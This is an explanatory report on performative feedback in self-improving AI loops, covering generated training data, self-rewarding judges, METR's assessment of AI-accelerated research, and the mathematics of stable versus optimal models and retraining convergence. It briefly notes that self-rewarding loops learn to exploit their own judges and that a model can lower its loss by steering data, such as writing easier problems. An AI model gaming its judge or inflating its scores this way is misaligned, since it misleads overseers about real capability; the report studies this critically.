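# Performative feedback in self-improving AI and the reliability of its own evaluations

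## Improvement loops that make their own data

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions and write code. For years, people wrote nearly all the text these models learned from and wrote the tests used to evaluate them. Developers now use models for a growing share of both jobs.

In an improvement loop, a system's outputs help to make the data, rewards, code or tests that produce its next version. For example, a developer who wants a model to get better at mathematics might have it write ten thousand problems and several solutions to each. A copy of the model grades the solutions, a program discards the ones with low grades, and the model trains on the rest. The new version then takes a mathematics test that includes questions the old version drafted. It scores 80, up from the old version's 70, so the developer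 keeps it and starts again.

The new version may well be better at mathematics, or the grading copy may give high marks to one style of solution that training mostly strengthened. If the test questions resemble the training problems, the score would rise in either case. A score of 80 is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because the model helped make everything the score is based on.

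The model influences this loop at four places: the training data, which consist of its own problems and solutions; the reward (the number that rates an output, here the grade); the acceptance rule (which decides what is kept for the next round, here the cut-off); and the test behind the reported score. If a developer chooses between candidate versions by their test scores, the test also becomes an acceptance rule, and the winning score will tend to overstate how well the chosen version does on fresh questions. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), an audit of papers on self-improving systems, therefore records whether each paper's headline number comes from the same tasks or signal used to select the changes.

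### Loss, reward and the KL penalty

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, written together as θ, which in a large language model are many billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes them to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction was. For a language model, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. This is about 0.7 if the model gave that word a 50% chance and 4.6 if it gave it a 1% chance. A model's risk is its average loss over all the data it might meet, and risk minimization means choosing the parameters that make this average as low as possible. In practice, developers can average only over a finite sample. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. An improvement loop breaks the textbook assumption that the data stay fixed while the parameters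 change.

Many of the tasks people give a language model have no single correct next word to train on. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

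The reward model has learned only from answers of a certain kind, so its scores become less dependable as the language model moves away from them. Developers therefore usually charge for the distance from an earlier model. With r for the reward, π for the model in training and π₀ for the earlier one, training maximises

average reward r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the answers y that the new model gives to prompts x. It is zero if the two models answer with the same probabilities. If the new model always gives an answer that the earlier one gave one time in a thousand, KL is log 1000, or about 6.9, and the change is a net gain only if it raises the reward by more than 6.9λ.

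### Where real systems let the model in

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and describes every improvement loop as "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". Systems differ a good deal in how much of that signal the model supplies.

Training on generated text can be the mildest case. In STaR, an early method that the survey cites, a model writes out its reasoning for questions with known answers, and only reasoning that ends in the known answer is used in the next round of training. The same kind of loop can also arise unplanned, when people post a model's text on the web and the developers of the next model collect it along with everything else. The only filter in that case is whatever led people to post the text.

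With self-reward, the model's influence reaches further in. Self-Rewarding Language Models, another system in the survey, write answers, grade them, and train towards the ones with the better grades, so data, reward and acceptance all run through one set of parameters. Chen and colleagues conclude that self-training works where a machine can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where it cannot, and that self-rewarding loops learn to exploit their own judges. (A judge is a model that scores or compares outputs.)

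RLHF can also let a model shape its own training data, even though people make the comparisons. Developers often run it in rounds, in which they train the model, collect comparisons of its new answers, refit the reward model and train again. Because the current model writes the answers that people compare, it influences what the next reward model learns. Raters who have used a model for months may also come to prefer the kind of answers it usually gives, which would influence their comparisons more slowly.

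Agents that rewrite their own code are a different kind of system. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, supported by scaffolding, which includes its instructions, its memory and the program that runs the loop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another survey, distinguishes a slower loop that changes the model's parameters from a faster one that changes the scaffolding. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses the faster loop. It edits its own code, tests the edited version on programming tasks and stores working versions as starting points for later edits. Because it doesn't train the model in the usual sense, the reliability of its reported improvement depends mostly on the rule for accepting new versions and on whether the tasks used to select a version are also used for the published result.

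For Chen and colleagues, the most important distinction is between loops with a fixed outside evaluator and loops that also change the criteria of improvement. They call the first kind convergent. That seems too strong as a general claim, because the data being evaluated can keep changing with the model even when the evaluator stays fixed. Whether the process settles then depends on how strongly the data respond to the model.

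### How much AI already builds AI

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this overstates the productivity gain. Full recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without people, had not yet happened. By September, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development under human supervision, and OpenAI had announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

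Claude also helps to produce some of these measurements. One of Anthropic's tests, scored by a timer and a fixed set of correctness checks, has the model speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But when Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, a Claude judge decided what counted as success. Another test used 129 moments in research sessions where the researcher had gone astray. A Claude judge that could see how each session had ended compared the researcher's next step with one proposed by a model, and it preferred Mythos Preview's proposal 64% of the time. Anthropic checked the judge on 127 other moments where the researcher's move had been strong, and there it preferred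 the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. This check shows that the judge doesn't always favor the model, but it could still have a smaller bias.

The 26% figure has a similar origin. Anthropic published it in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 development tasks from its internal records, Claude investigated how staff and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude assigned each task a level of automation. The AI-led share was under 1% in February. More lenient grading seems unlikely to account for such a steep rise, but the exact level depends on a model's judgment of work done by the same family of models.

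METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the effect from outside. Over eleven weeks, it interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute and staffing. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributes some 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous nineteen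 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger speedup of the researchers. Capability grows through training compute and better algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. If labour and experimental compute matter equally for finding better algorithms, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She settles on roughly ten times because ideas get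 harder to find as research moves faster, and calls the number very uncertain.

Readers can check only part of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speedup. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that the benchmarks reward answers a machine can mark right or wrong, which recent training methods also target, so the gains may not extend to choosing research questions or abandoning a failed approach. He describes Anthropic as having commissioned the work, while Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment beyond free use of the models. His main objection holds either way, because the doubling was measured in scores on checkable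 tasks.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Social scientists described the underlying problem long before language models existed. In *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928), Oskar Morgenstern argued that people's reactions to a published economic forecast can make it wrong, and he doubted that accurate public forecasting was possible. Robert Merton described the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). When a false rumour spreads that a bank is insolvent, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails, which makes the rumour true.

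In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election predictions, asked whether a forecaster could allow for people's reaction to the forecast. Let p be the vote share that a pollster publishes for a candidate, and f(p) the share that the candidate then receives. A correct public forecast is a fixed point of f, a value p for which f(p) = p. If f is continuous, a fixed point must exist, because f(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, and so must be zero for some p from 0 to 1.

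Suppose 52% would vote for a candidate if the published forecast were 50%, and each point above 50 adds half a point of support. The result for a forecast p is then f(p) = 0.52 + 0.5(p − 0.5). A pollster who publishes 52% sees a result of 53%, and one who publishes 54% is exactly right. Starting from 52% and publishing each result as the next forecast gives 53%, 53.5%, 53.75% and so on, approaching 54%. But a correct forecast may not exist if f is discontinuous. If voters desert any candidate forecast to get 50% or more, leaving 45%, and rally to any candidate forecast to get less, giving 55%, no published number can be correct. If voters instead have no opinions of their own and simply copy the poll, f(p) = p and every forecast comes true, whatever the pollster knew.

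*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) brought this reasoning into machine learning. A model with parameters θ replaces the forecast, and a distribution map D(θ), which gives the data that result from using that model, replaces the voters' reaction. A prediction is performative if it changes the data in this way. For example, when a bank charges a borrower a higher interest rate because it estimates a high risk of default, the higher rate makes default more likely. The paper distinguishes a model that stays the same when retrained on the data resulting from its use from one that performs best on the data resulting from its use. In an improvement loop, the model affects the data through generation, grading and filtering, which developers can change far more easily than a pollster can change how voters react.

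The first question for any such loop is when it reaches a fixed point that deserves trust. In the polling example, the 54% depends on what voters thought before any poll appeared, but if voters copy the poll, the fixed point is wherever the pollster started. The second question is when a good score only confirms what the loop has already done. Answering it requires a reference evaluation, a test whose items, labels and scoring the loop has not influenced. For the mathematics model, the two questions are whether the loop would lead to much the same place from a different starting model, and whether the ten-point gain persists on problems that no version of the model wrote or graded.

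## Stable models and optimal models

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues distinguish two kinds of success for a model that helps produce its own data, stability and optimality. A pollster's forecast is stable if it comes true after it is published, leaving no error to correct. The stable model and the optimal model are often different.

### Two ways to be best

Let z stand for one example, such as a question with its answer, and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss on that example of the model with parameters θ. With D(θ) again for the data that result from using that model, the loss of one model on another model's data is

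DPR(θ, θ′) = the average of ℓ(z; θ′) over examples z drawn from D(θ)

Perdomo and colleagues call this the decoupled performative risk. Model θ produces the data and model θ′ takes the test. When one model does both, the result is its performative risk, PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ). The two definitions of success are:

- θ is performatively stable if DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ, θ′) for every model θ′
- θ is performatively optimal if DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ′, θ′) for every model θ′

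Stable and optimal models can be defined using a table of losses, with a row for each model that could produce the data and a column for each model that could be tested on it. A stable model has the lowest loss in its own row, so retraining on its data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest loss on the diagonal, where each model is tested on the data it produces. In game theory, this is the leader's best move in a Stackelberg equilibrium. If the data don't depend on the model, all the rows are the same and the two definitions agree.

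A developer can check whether a model is stable by fitting a new model to the current data and seeing whether it does better. Checking whether a model is optimal is much harder, because the data from one model generally give no information about how another would do once deployed. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey, compares stable points to echo chambers because the data never show that the model could be improved, though a model with a lower loss may exist.

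### A coin that responds to its forecaster

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X, either 1 or −1, carries some information about the next toss. The model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the coin then lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX. μ measures how X is related to the toss when no forecast influences it, and ε measures how strongly the forecast influences the toss. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where heads counts as 1 and tails as 0.

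Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2. With no model at work, the coin lands heads 70% of the time when X = 1 and 30% when X = −1. Once a model is in use, the coin's lean away from one half is q = 0.2 + 0.2θ, and the average loss is

PR(θ) = (0.25 − q²) + (q − θ)² = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ²

The first bracket comes from the randomness of the coin and the second from the error in the forecast. A developer who ignores the feedback and fits the original coin chooses θ = 0.20. Retraining sets the new θ equal to the current lean. A stable model must therefore satisfy θ = 0.2 + 0.2θ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The performative risk is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333.

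| Model | θ | Forecast of heads when X = 1 | Actual chance once deployed | Loss on its own data | Loss on the original coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 | 0.210 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0.2125 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 | 0.228 |

The loss on the model's own data falls from each row to the next, while the loss on the original coin rises. A developer who saw only the first loss would report steady progress. The optimal model's forecast is wrong even for the coin it has influenced, at 83.3% when the actual chance is 76.7%. It still has the lowest loss on its own data because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the loss by more than the error raises it.

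Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these effects by writing the performative risk as

PR(θ) = DPR(φ, θ) + [DPR(θ, θ) − DPR(φ, θ)]

where φ is the model whose data are currently available. They call lowering the first term learning, and lowering the term in brackets, by moving the data somewhere easier, steering. Let φ be a model that always forecasts 50%, which leaves the coin as it was. Between θ = 0.20 and θ = 0.333, the first term rises from 0.210 to 0.228 and the bracket falls from −0.016 to −0.044, so the whole improvement comes from steering. The mathematics model in the earlier example could lower its loss in the same way by writing easier problems.

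Retraining would also replace the optimal model with a worse one. The optimal model produces data with a lean of about 0.267, so a developer who fitted a new model to those data would choose θ = 0.267 and expect the loss to fall from 0.183 to 0.179. After deployment the coin would shift again, and the new model's loss would be 0.186.

This gap between scoring well and being accurate is common. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) studies forecasters who know how their forecasts affect events. A proper scoring rule gives an honest forecast the best expected score if the forecast cannot affect the outcome. The paper proves that when the forecast can affect the outcome, and the outcome's probability is a smooth function of the forecast drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, a score-maximising forecast strictly between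 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point. In the paper's simulations, errors of more than 5–10% were common.

An optimal model can exist even where no stable one does. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model publishes a number θ from 0 to 1. The outcome is 0 if θ is at least one half and 1 otherwise, and the loss is again the squared error. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The optimal model publishes one half and has a loss of 0.25. The outcome is then certain to be 0, so a forecast of 0 would have no loss on the same data.

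Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, avoid this problem by letting the developer choose at random among several models. They call a mixture stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. For convex losses, such as squared error, they prove that there are mixtures arbitrarily close to stable, however the data respond. In the example, a developer could toss a fair coin to choose between 0.5 and 0.499. This mixture is almost stable, but only because it makes the outcome as hard to predict as a coin toss. The outcomes 0 and 1 would be equally common, the mixture's average loss would be 0.2505, and no single forecast could get below 0.25 on those outcomes.

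### How far apart they can be

If the data respond weakly, stable and optimal models must be close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most

2·L_z·ε/γ

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution moves per unit of change in the parameters, and L_z limits how much the loss changes per unit of change in an example. The curvature γ ensures that a model at distance d from the best one for some data has a loss at least γd²/2 higher on those data.

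Let d be the distance between the stable and the optimal model. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss is at least γd²/2 higher than the stable model's. When each model is evaluated on its own data, the optimal model's loss is no higher than the stable model's. Moving the optimal model from its own data to the stable model's data must therefore raise its loss by at least γd²/2. But the two distributions are at most εd apart, so the move raises its loss by at most L_z·ε·d. So γd²/2 ≤ L_z·ε·d, and dividing by γd/2 gives the bound d ≤ 2L_z·ε/γ.

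For the coin, if θ can range from 0 to 1, then ε = 0.2, γ = 2 and L_z = 2. The bound is 0.4 and the actual distance is about 0.083. The bound is most useful when ε is small, because a developer who has reached a stable model then knows that no optimal model is far away.

With stronger feedback, the bound may exclude nothing. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case where the only stable model is the worst one available. In a simple version, θ ranges from −1 to 1, every example equals 0.75θ, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. The performative risk is then −0.25θ², which is highest at θ = 0. When θ = 0 is in use, every example is 0 and the loss on those data is θ²/2, so retraining returns 0. Starting from θ = 1, retraining gives 0.75, then 0.5625, and continues towards 0. The performative risk rises from −0.25 to −0.14 to −0.08, even though each step chooses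 the best model for the current data. The bound allows the stable and optimal models to be up to 1.5 apart, but no model is more than 1 away from the stable one.

The bound does not apply to language models, because a neural network's loss lacks the required curvature in its parameters. Farina and Perdomo regard it as an open question which natural conditions would make stable and optimal models coincide. Even if they did coincide, both definitions would concern only losses on data that the models had influenced.

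### When a fixed point deserves trust

Suppose a model answers arithmetic questions and its answers become the labels for its next round of training. If it assigns probability 1 to 418 as the answer to 17 × 24, which is actually 408, the label will be 418 and the loss will be zero. Retraining returns the same answer, so the model is stable on this question. It is also optimal, because no model can have a loss below zero.

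An answer can be both stable and optimal and still be false, so in this report a fixed point is trustworthy if it meets three conditions. This criterion is not standard in the literature on performative prediction.

The model must be at least approximately stable. If retraining on its own data would change it substantially, the reported score applies to a model that the next round will replace.

Information from outside the loop must also determine where the fixed point lies. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper forecasts the chance of a bank run, and readers' reactions would make any of three forecasts, 10%, 60% or 90%, exactly right. If the newspaper kept publishing the chance that resulted from its previous forecast, its forecasts would move towards 10% from any start below 60% and towards 90% from any start above 60%. The final forecast would be accurate, but the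 first forecast would have decided whether the bank was likely to survive.

The coin does not have this problem. Retraining leads to 0.25 from every starting point, and changing μ would change the result. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) describes a general version, in which the training target is a stable signal plus b times the current prediction. If b is not 1, the fixed point is the signal divided by 1 − b, which for the coin is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If b is 1 and the signal isn't zero, no stable model exists.

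Developers can test for outside influence by starting the loop from different models and by changing the outside data. They need both tests because a loop that always ends in empty answers would reach the same end point from every start, whatever the facts were. A loop can pass both tests and still produce an incorrect result. If human graders consistently prefer long answers, their preference is outside information and can determine the end point just as the truth would. The score must therefore also hold on a reference evaluation, which the loop has not influenced.

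### Which world should count

The stable coin model meets the first two conditions, but its loss is 0.1875 on its own data and 0.2125 on the original coin. One could object that the original coin no longer matters. Anyone betting on the next toss wants the current chance of heads, which is 75%, and a model that predicts the old 70% is out of date.

For many forecasts, it would make little sense to prefer a model whose predictions still came true after people acted on them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, more of these students graduate and the original predictions turn out too pessimistic.

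Accuracy in the world that a model has changed is also a poor measure of success. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example from cancer care. A hospital that used to offer palliative radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer decides to reserve it for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they lose the treatment, although such tumours respond to it better. These patients now die sooner, and the model separates long from short survivors even more clearly. In the paper's simple setting, where a hospital goes from treating everyone to treating only patients with a good prognosis, better separation after deployment always means that the model has done harm. The hospital would instead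 need to compare survival with and without the new policy.

The mistake would also be harder to notice, because the hospital would no longer see how patients with fast-growing tumours fare when treated. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* identifies this obstacle to learning as the core epistemic problem with such predictions.

The objection fails when the target is a fixed fact. The product of 17 and 24 is 408 whichever model is in use, so a loop that settles on 418 has changed only its labels. Whether a proof is valid or a program returns the right output for a given input doesn't depend on the model either. For these tasks, a good score on the loop's own data doesn't show that the correct answers have changed, and the reference evaluation should take precedence.

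However, the loop can also change a model's actual ability. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* illustrates the difference between real and apparent improvement with a teacher who expects a student to do well. The teacher may set harder exercises, from which the student learns more, or may mark the same work more generously. Both raise the student's grade, but only the first improves the student's knowledge. A multiple-choice test with an undisputed answer key leaves little room for generous marking. Similarly, a fixed answer key would rule out that the mathematics model's score rose only because its grading copy had become more lenient.

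## When repeated retraining converges

A developer who wants a stable model will usually deploy a model, fit the best model to the data that result, deploy that one, and repeat. This retraining procedure is called repeated risk minimization. In the polling example, it brought the forecasts steadily closer to 54%. In the threshold example, where the outcome was 0 for any forecast of at least one half and 1 otherwise, the forecasts alternated between 0 and 1 forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the procedure must converge under certain conditions.

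### The convergence theorem

Let G(θ) be the model that retraining returns when the data come from θ. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The loss is smooth. Its gradient, or slope with respect to the parameters, changes by at most L per unit of change in the parameters or in the example.
- The loss is strongly convex, with curvature γ. Its slope therefore grows by at least γ per unit of distance from the best model.
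- The data have sensitivity ε, measured in earth mover's distance, the average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other.

For any two models θ and θ′, it follows that

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖, where ρ = εL/γ

If ρ is below 1, exactly one stable model exists, and after each round of retraining the distance to it is at most ρ times what it was before.

The proof compares the refits of two models, G(θ) and G(θ′), which are a distance d apart, using the slope of the average loss at G(θ′). On the data from θ, the best model is G(θ) and the loss has curvature at least γ, so the slope at G(θ′) is at least γd. On the data from θ′, G(θ′) is itself the best model, so the slope there is zero (a best model at the edge of the allowed range needs a little more care). Switching between the two sets of data therefore changes the slope by at least γd. By the sensitivity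 assumption, the two sets are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart, and each unit of that distance changes the slope by at most L. This gives γd ≤ Lε‖θ − θ′‖, and dividing by γ gives the inequality.

A map is a contraction if it multiplies every distance by at most a fixed factor ρ < 1, and Banach's fixed-point theorem shows that a contraction has exactly one fixed point. When retraining is a contraction, that fixed point is the stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged. There cannot be two different stable models, because retraining would keep the distance between them the same, and a contraction must reduce it. A stable model exists because each step of retraining is at most ρ times as long as the one before, so the steps add up to a finite distance and the models approach a limit, which is stable.

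Suppose a tool predicts how many minutes an engineer will need to review a piece of code, and engineers pace themselves partly by the prediction. When the tool predicts θ minutes, reviews take 6 + 0.5θ minutes on average. With squared error as the loss, L and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so ρ is 0.5. The stable prediction is 12 minutes.

| Round | Starting from 0 | Starting from 40 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
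| 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 6 | 26 | 20 |
| 2 | 9 | 19 | 10 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 15.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 11.25 | 13.75 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 11.625 | 12.875 | 1.25 |

Starting from 40 minutes, the prediction takes 12 rounds to come within 0.01 minutes of 12 minutes. If ρ were 0.99, covering the same distance to the same precision could take 790 rounds.

Kehrenberg and colleagues note that, in practice, developers stop once an update falls below some threshold. But the remaining distance can be as large as the last update times ρ/(1 − ρ), which is the size of the update itself when ρ = 0.5 and 99 times that size when ρ = 0.99.

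Developers also fit each model to a finite sample. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining still reaches a small neighbourhood of the stable model and stays there. Their proof requires ρ to be below one half, and the sample it needs grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, study how sampling errors carry over from one round to the next. An error in one model shifts the data for the next, so each model inherits part of the previous error and adds its own. In a simulation where each refit moved by about 0.57 per unit of change in the deployed model, they computed 95% confidence intervals that ignored the inherited part. After 20 rounds, these intervals contained the stable point 92% of the time. An interval computed after a single round contained it 4% of the time, because one refit was not enough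 to reach it.

### Without one of the assumptions

Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is missing. Perdomo and colleagues show why curvature matters with a loss that is linear in the parameter. The model θ lies between −1 and 1, every example z equals εθ, and the loss is L·z·θ, where ε and L are positive. If the current model is 0.1, the examples are positive, so the model with the lowest loss on them is −1. That model makes the examples negative, so the next model is 1, and retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever. The model 0 is stable, but retraining never reaches it from any other starting point. This happens however small ε is, because without curvature any nonzero z puts the lowest loss at one end of the range.

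Adding a penalty of γθ²/2 to the loss makes retraining converge in this example. Each refit then gives −ρθ, so with ρ = 0.5, retraining from θ = 1 gives −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on toward 0. Penalties on large parameters, known as regularization, are common in machine learning, and a large enough penalty always brings ρ below 1 when ε is finite. But the penalty also changes which model is stable. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that it can remove the stable points a developer cared about.

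The threshold example has plenty of curvature, but no finite ε bounds how much its data change with the forecast. Forecasts of 0.499 and 0.5 differ by 0.001, while their outcomes differ by 1, and the ratio of the outcome gap to the forecast gap grows without limit as forecasts on opposite sides of the threshold get closer. Cutoffs also create jumps in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of Wisconsin public schools, where students with predicted scores below a cutoff qualify for help and the chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

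An improvement loop has the same feature if it keeps only solutions graded at least 7 out of 10. Suppose thousands of solutions use the same method, and the grading model gives them all 6.9. None of them enters the training set, but a tiny change in the grader's parameters could raise their grade to 7 and admit them all. The jump is less of a problem when grades are spread out, because a small change then moves only a few solutions past the cutoff.

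Feedback can also be smooth but too strong for retraining to converge. If reviews took 6 + θ minutes on average, ρ would be 1, and each round of retraining would add six minutes to the prediction.

### Measuring the response in predictions

People react to a model's predictions and never see its parameters, so it is odd to measure how much the data shift per unit of change in the parameters. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) assume that the data depend on the model only through its predictions. The loss then needs curvature only as a function of the prediction. Squared error has this curvature even when the prediction comes from a neural network and the loss is not convex in the network's parameters.

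In exchange, they need a stricter measure of how far the data move, the χ² divergence. It squares the change in each example's probability and divides by the old probability, so it becomes infinite if deployment produces examples that had no chance of appearing before. They require this divergence to be at most ε times the squared distance between the predictions. Retraining is then a contraction if

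√(Cε) · M/γ < 1

where M is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the prediction. The constant C limits how much deployment can reduce the weight of any kind of input. The stricter measure is necessary for this argument. With earth mover's distance in its place, the paper constructs a loop that alternates between two models for any value of ε.

The result also assumes that the average of two available models is available, which is generally false for networks of a fixed size. For networks with squared error, the paper proves a weaker result, in which the left side of the condition doubles and retraining only gets near the stable predictor. How near depends on how closely the networks can approximate the ideal predictions.

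Mofakhami and colleagues tested this on credit data using a small network with six hidden units. In their simulation, the model rejects each loan applicant with a probability equal to a fixed base rate plus the predicted risk, and rejected applicants take someone else's values for the features they can easily change. The theorem guarantees convergence for base rates above about 0.67, and retraining did converge at 0.7 and 0.9. But this is an easy test, because at a base rate of 0.9 every applicant's chance of rejection is between 90% and 100%, so the model has very little influence on the data.

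### Just above ρ = 1

Anagnostides and colleagues show that the failure of retraining at ρ = 1 reflects a difficulty in the problem itself, not just a weakness of retraining. Once ρ slightly exceeds 1, finding a stable model by any method is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an efficient way to find one. The best-known is computing a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone. An efficient method for finding stable models would also solve every problem in this class efficiently, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

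The proof encodes the problem of finding a fixed point as a feedback loop. Let T be any continuous function that maps the range of allowed parameters into itself, and suppose that deploying θ produces data located a small fraction λ of the way from θ to T(θ). With a simple quadratic loss, retraining returns that location, so the loop's stable models are the fixed points of T. These can be very hard to find, even though ρ exceeds 1 by at most λ times a constant.

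The value of ρ at which finding a stable model becomes hard depends on the precision required. For a model that is stable to within a tolerance δ, hard cases exist with ρ no larger than about 1 + 68δ, or 1.068 for a tolerance of 0.001. They exist even when the loss is a squared distance and the data respond linearly, provided the parameters must stay within fixed limits. The paper gives an efficient algorithm for values of ρ even closer to 1, which exceed it by a very small amount. Any method that learns about the loop only by retraining may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

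These are worst cases. Hardt proves that suitably regularized retraining converges, however strong the feedback, if part of the target comes from outside the loop.

### Random mixtures of models

A developer who chooses at random among several models can avoid the hard cases. Farina and Perdomo prove that many standard training methods produce a stable mixture of models as they run, however the data change in response to the models.

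Their result uses regret. An online algorithm picks a model, receives an example, incurs the loss on it and picks again. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same examples. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret per round tends to zero whatever the examples are, even if an adversary chooses each example after seeing the current model. Gradient descent with suitable step sizes has this property if the loss is convex, and refitting to all the data collected so far has it if the loss is strongly convex.

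An algorithm with little regret produces a stable mixture of models. In each round the example comes from the data that the current model produces, so over many rounds the examples amount to a sample from the data of an equal mixture of all the models used. Because the algorithm has little regret, no single model would have done much better on those examples. Apart from sampling error, which averages out, this is the definition of a stable mixture. The argument doesn't depend on how sensitive the data is to the model, because the algorithm would have little regret even if an adversary chose the examples. For squared error on numbers between 0 and 1, refitting to all past data for 1,000 rounds gives a mixture that no single model can beat by more than about 0.008 in expectation.

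In the threshold example, refitting to all past outcomes means forecasting their average. Starting from 0, the forecasts are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching one half. The mixture of these forecasts becomes stable, and its average loss approaches 0.25. Like the equal mixture of 0.5 and 0.499 discussed earlier, it does no better than guessing. The optimal model's loss is also 0.25, so the mixture is close to optimal too.

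The guarantee disappears if the developer deploys only the last model, because no single model is stable in this example.

A mixture built this way may require thousands of deployments, each of which can be slow and expensive. In September 2026, Farina and Perdomo published a method that needs about d·log(1/δ) deployments for d parameters and a tolerance of δ. Each deployment measures the average slope of the loss at one model, which rules out roughly a constant fraction of the remaining possibilities. When few enough remain, the method computes the weights of the mixture without further deployments. They prove that no method can do much better when the tolerance is small. If ρ is at most 1, the average of the models in the mixture is itself a stable model, even at ρ = 1, where plain retraining can fail.

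This is a large saving for a model with five parameters, but the method is of no direct use for a language model with billions of parameters, because d·log(1/δ) is then also in the billions.

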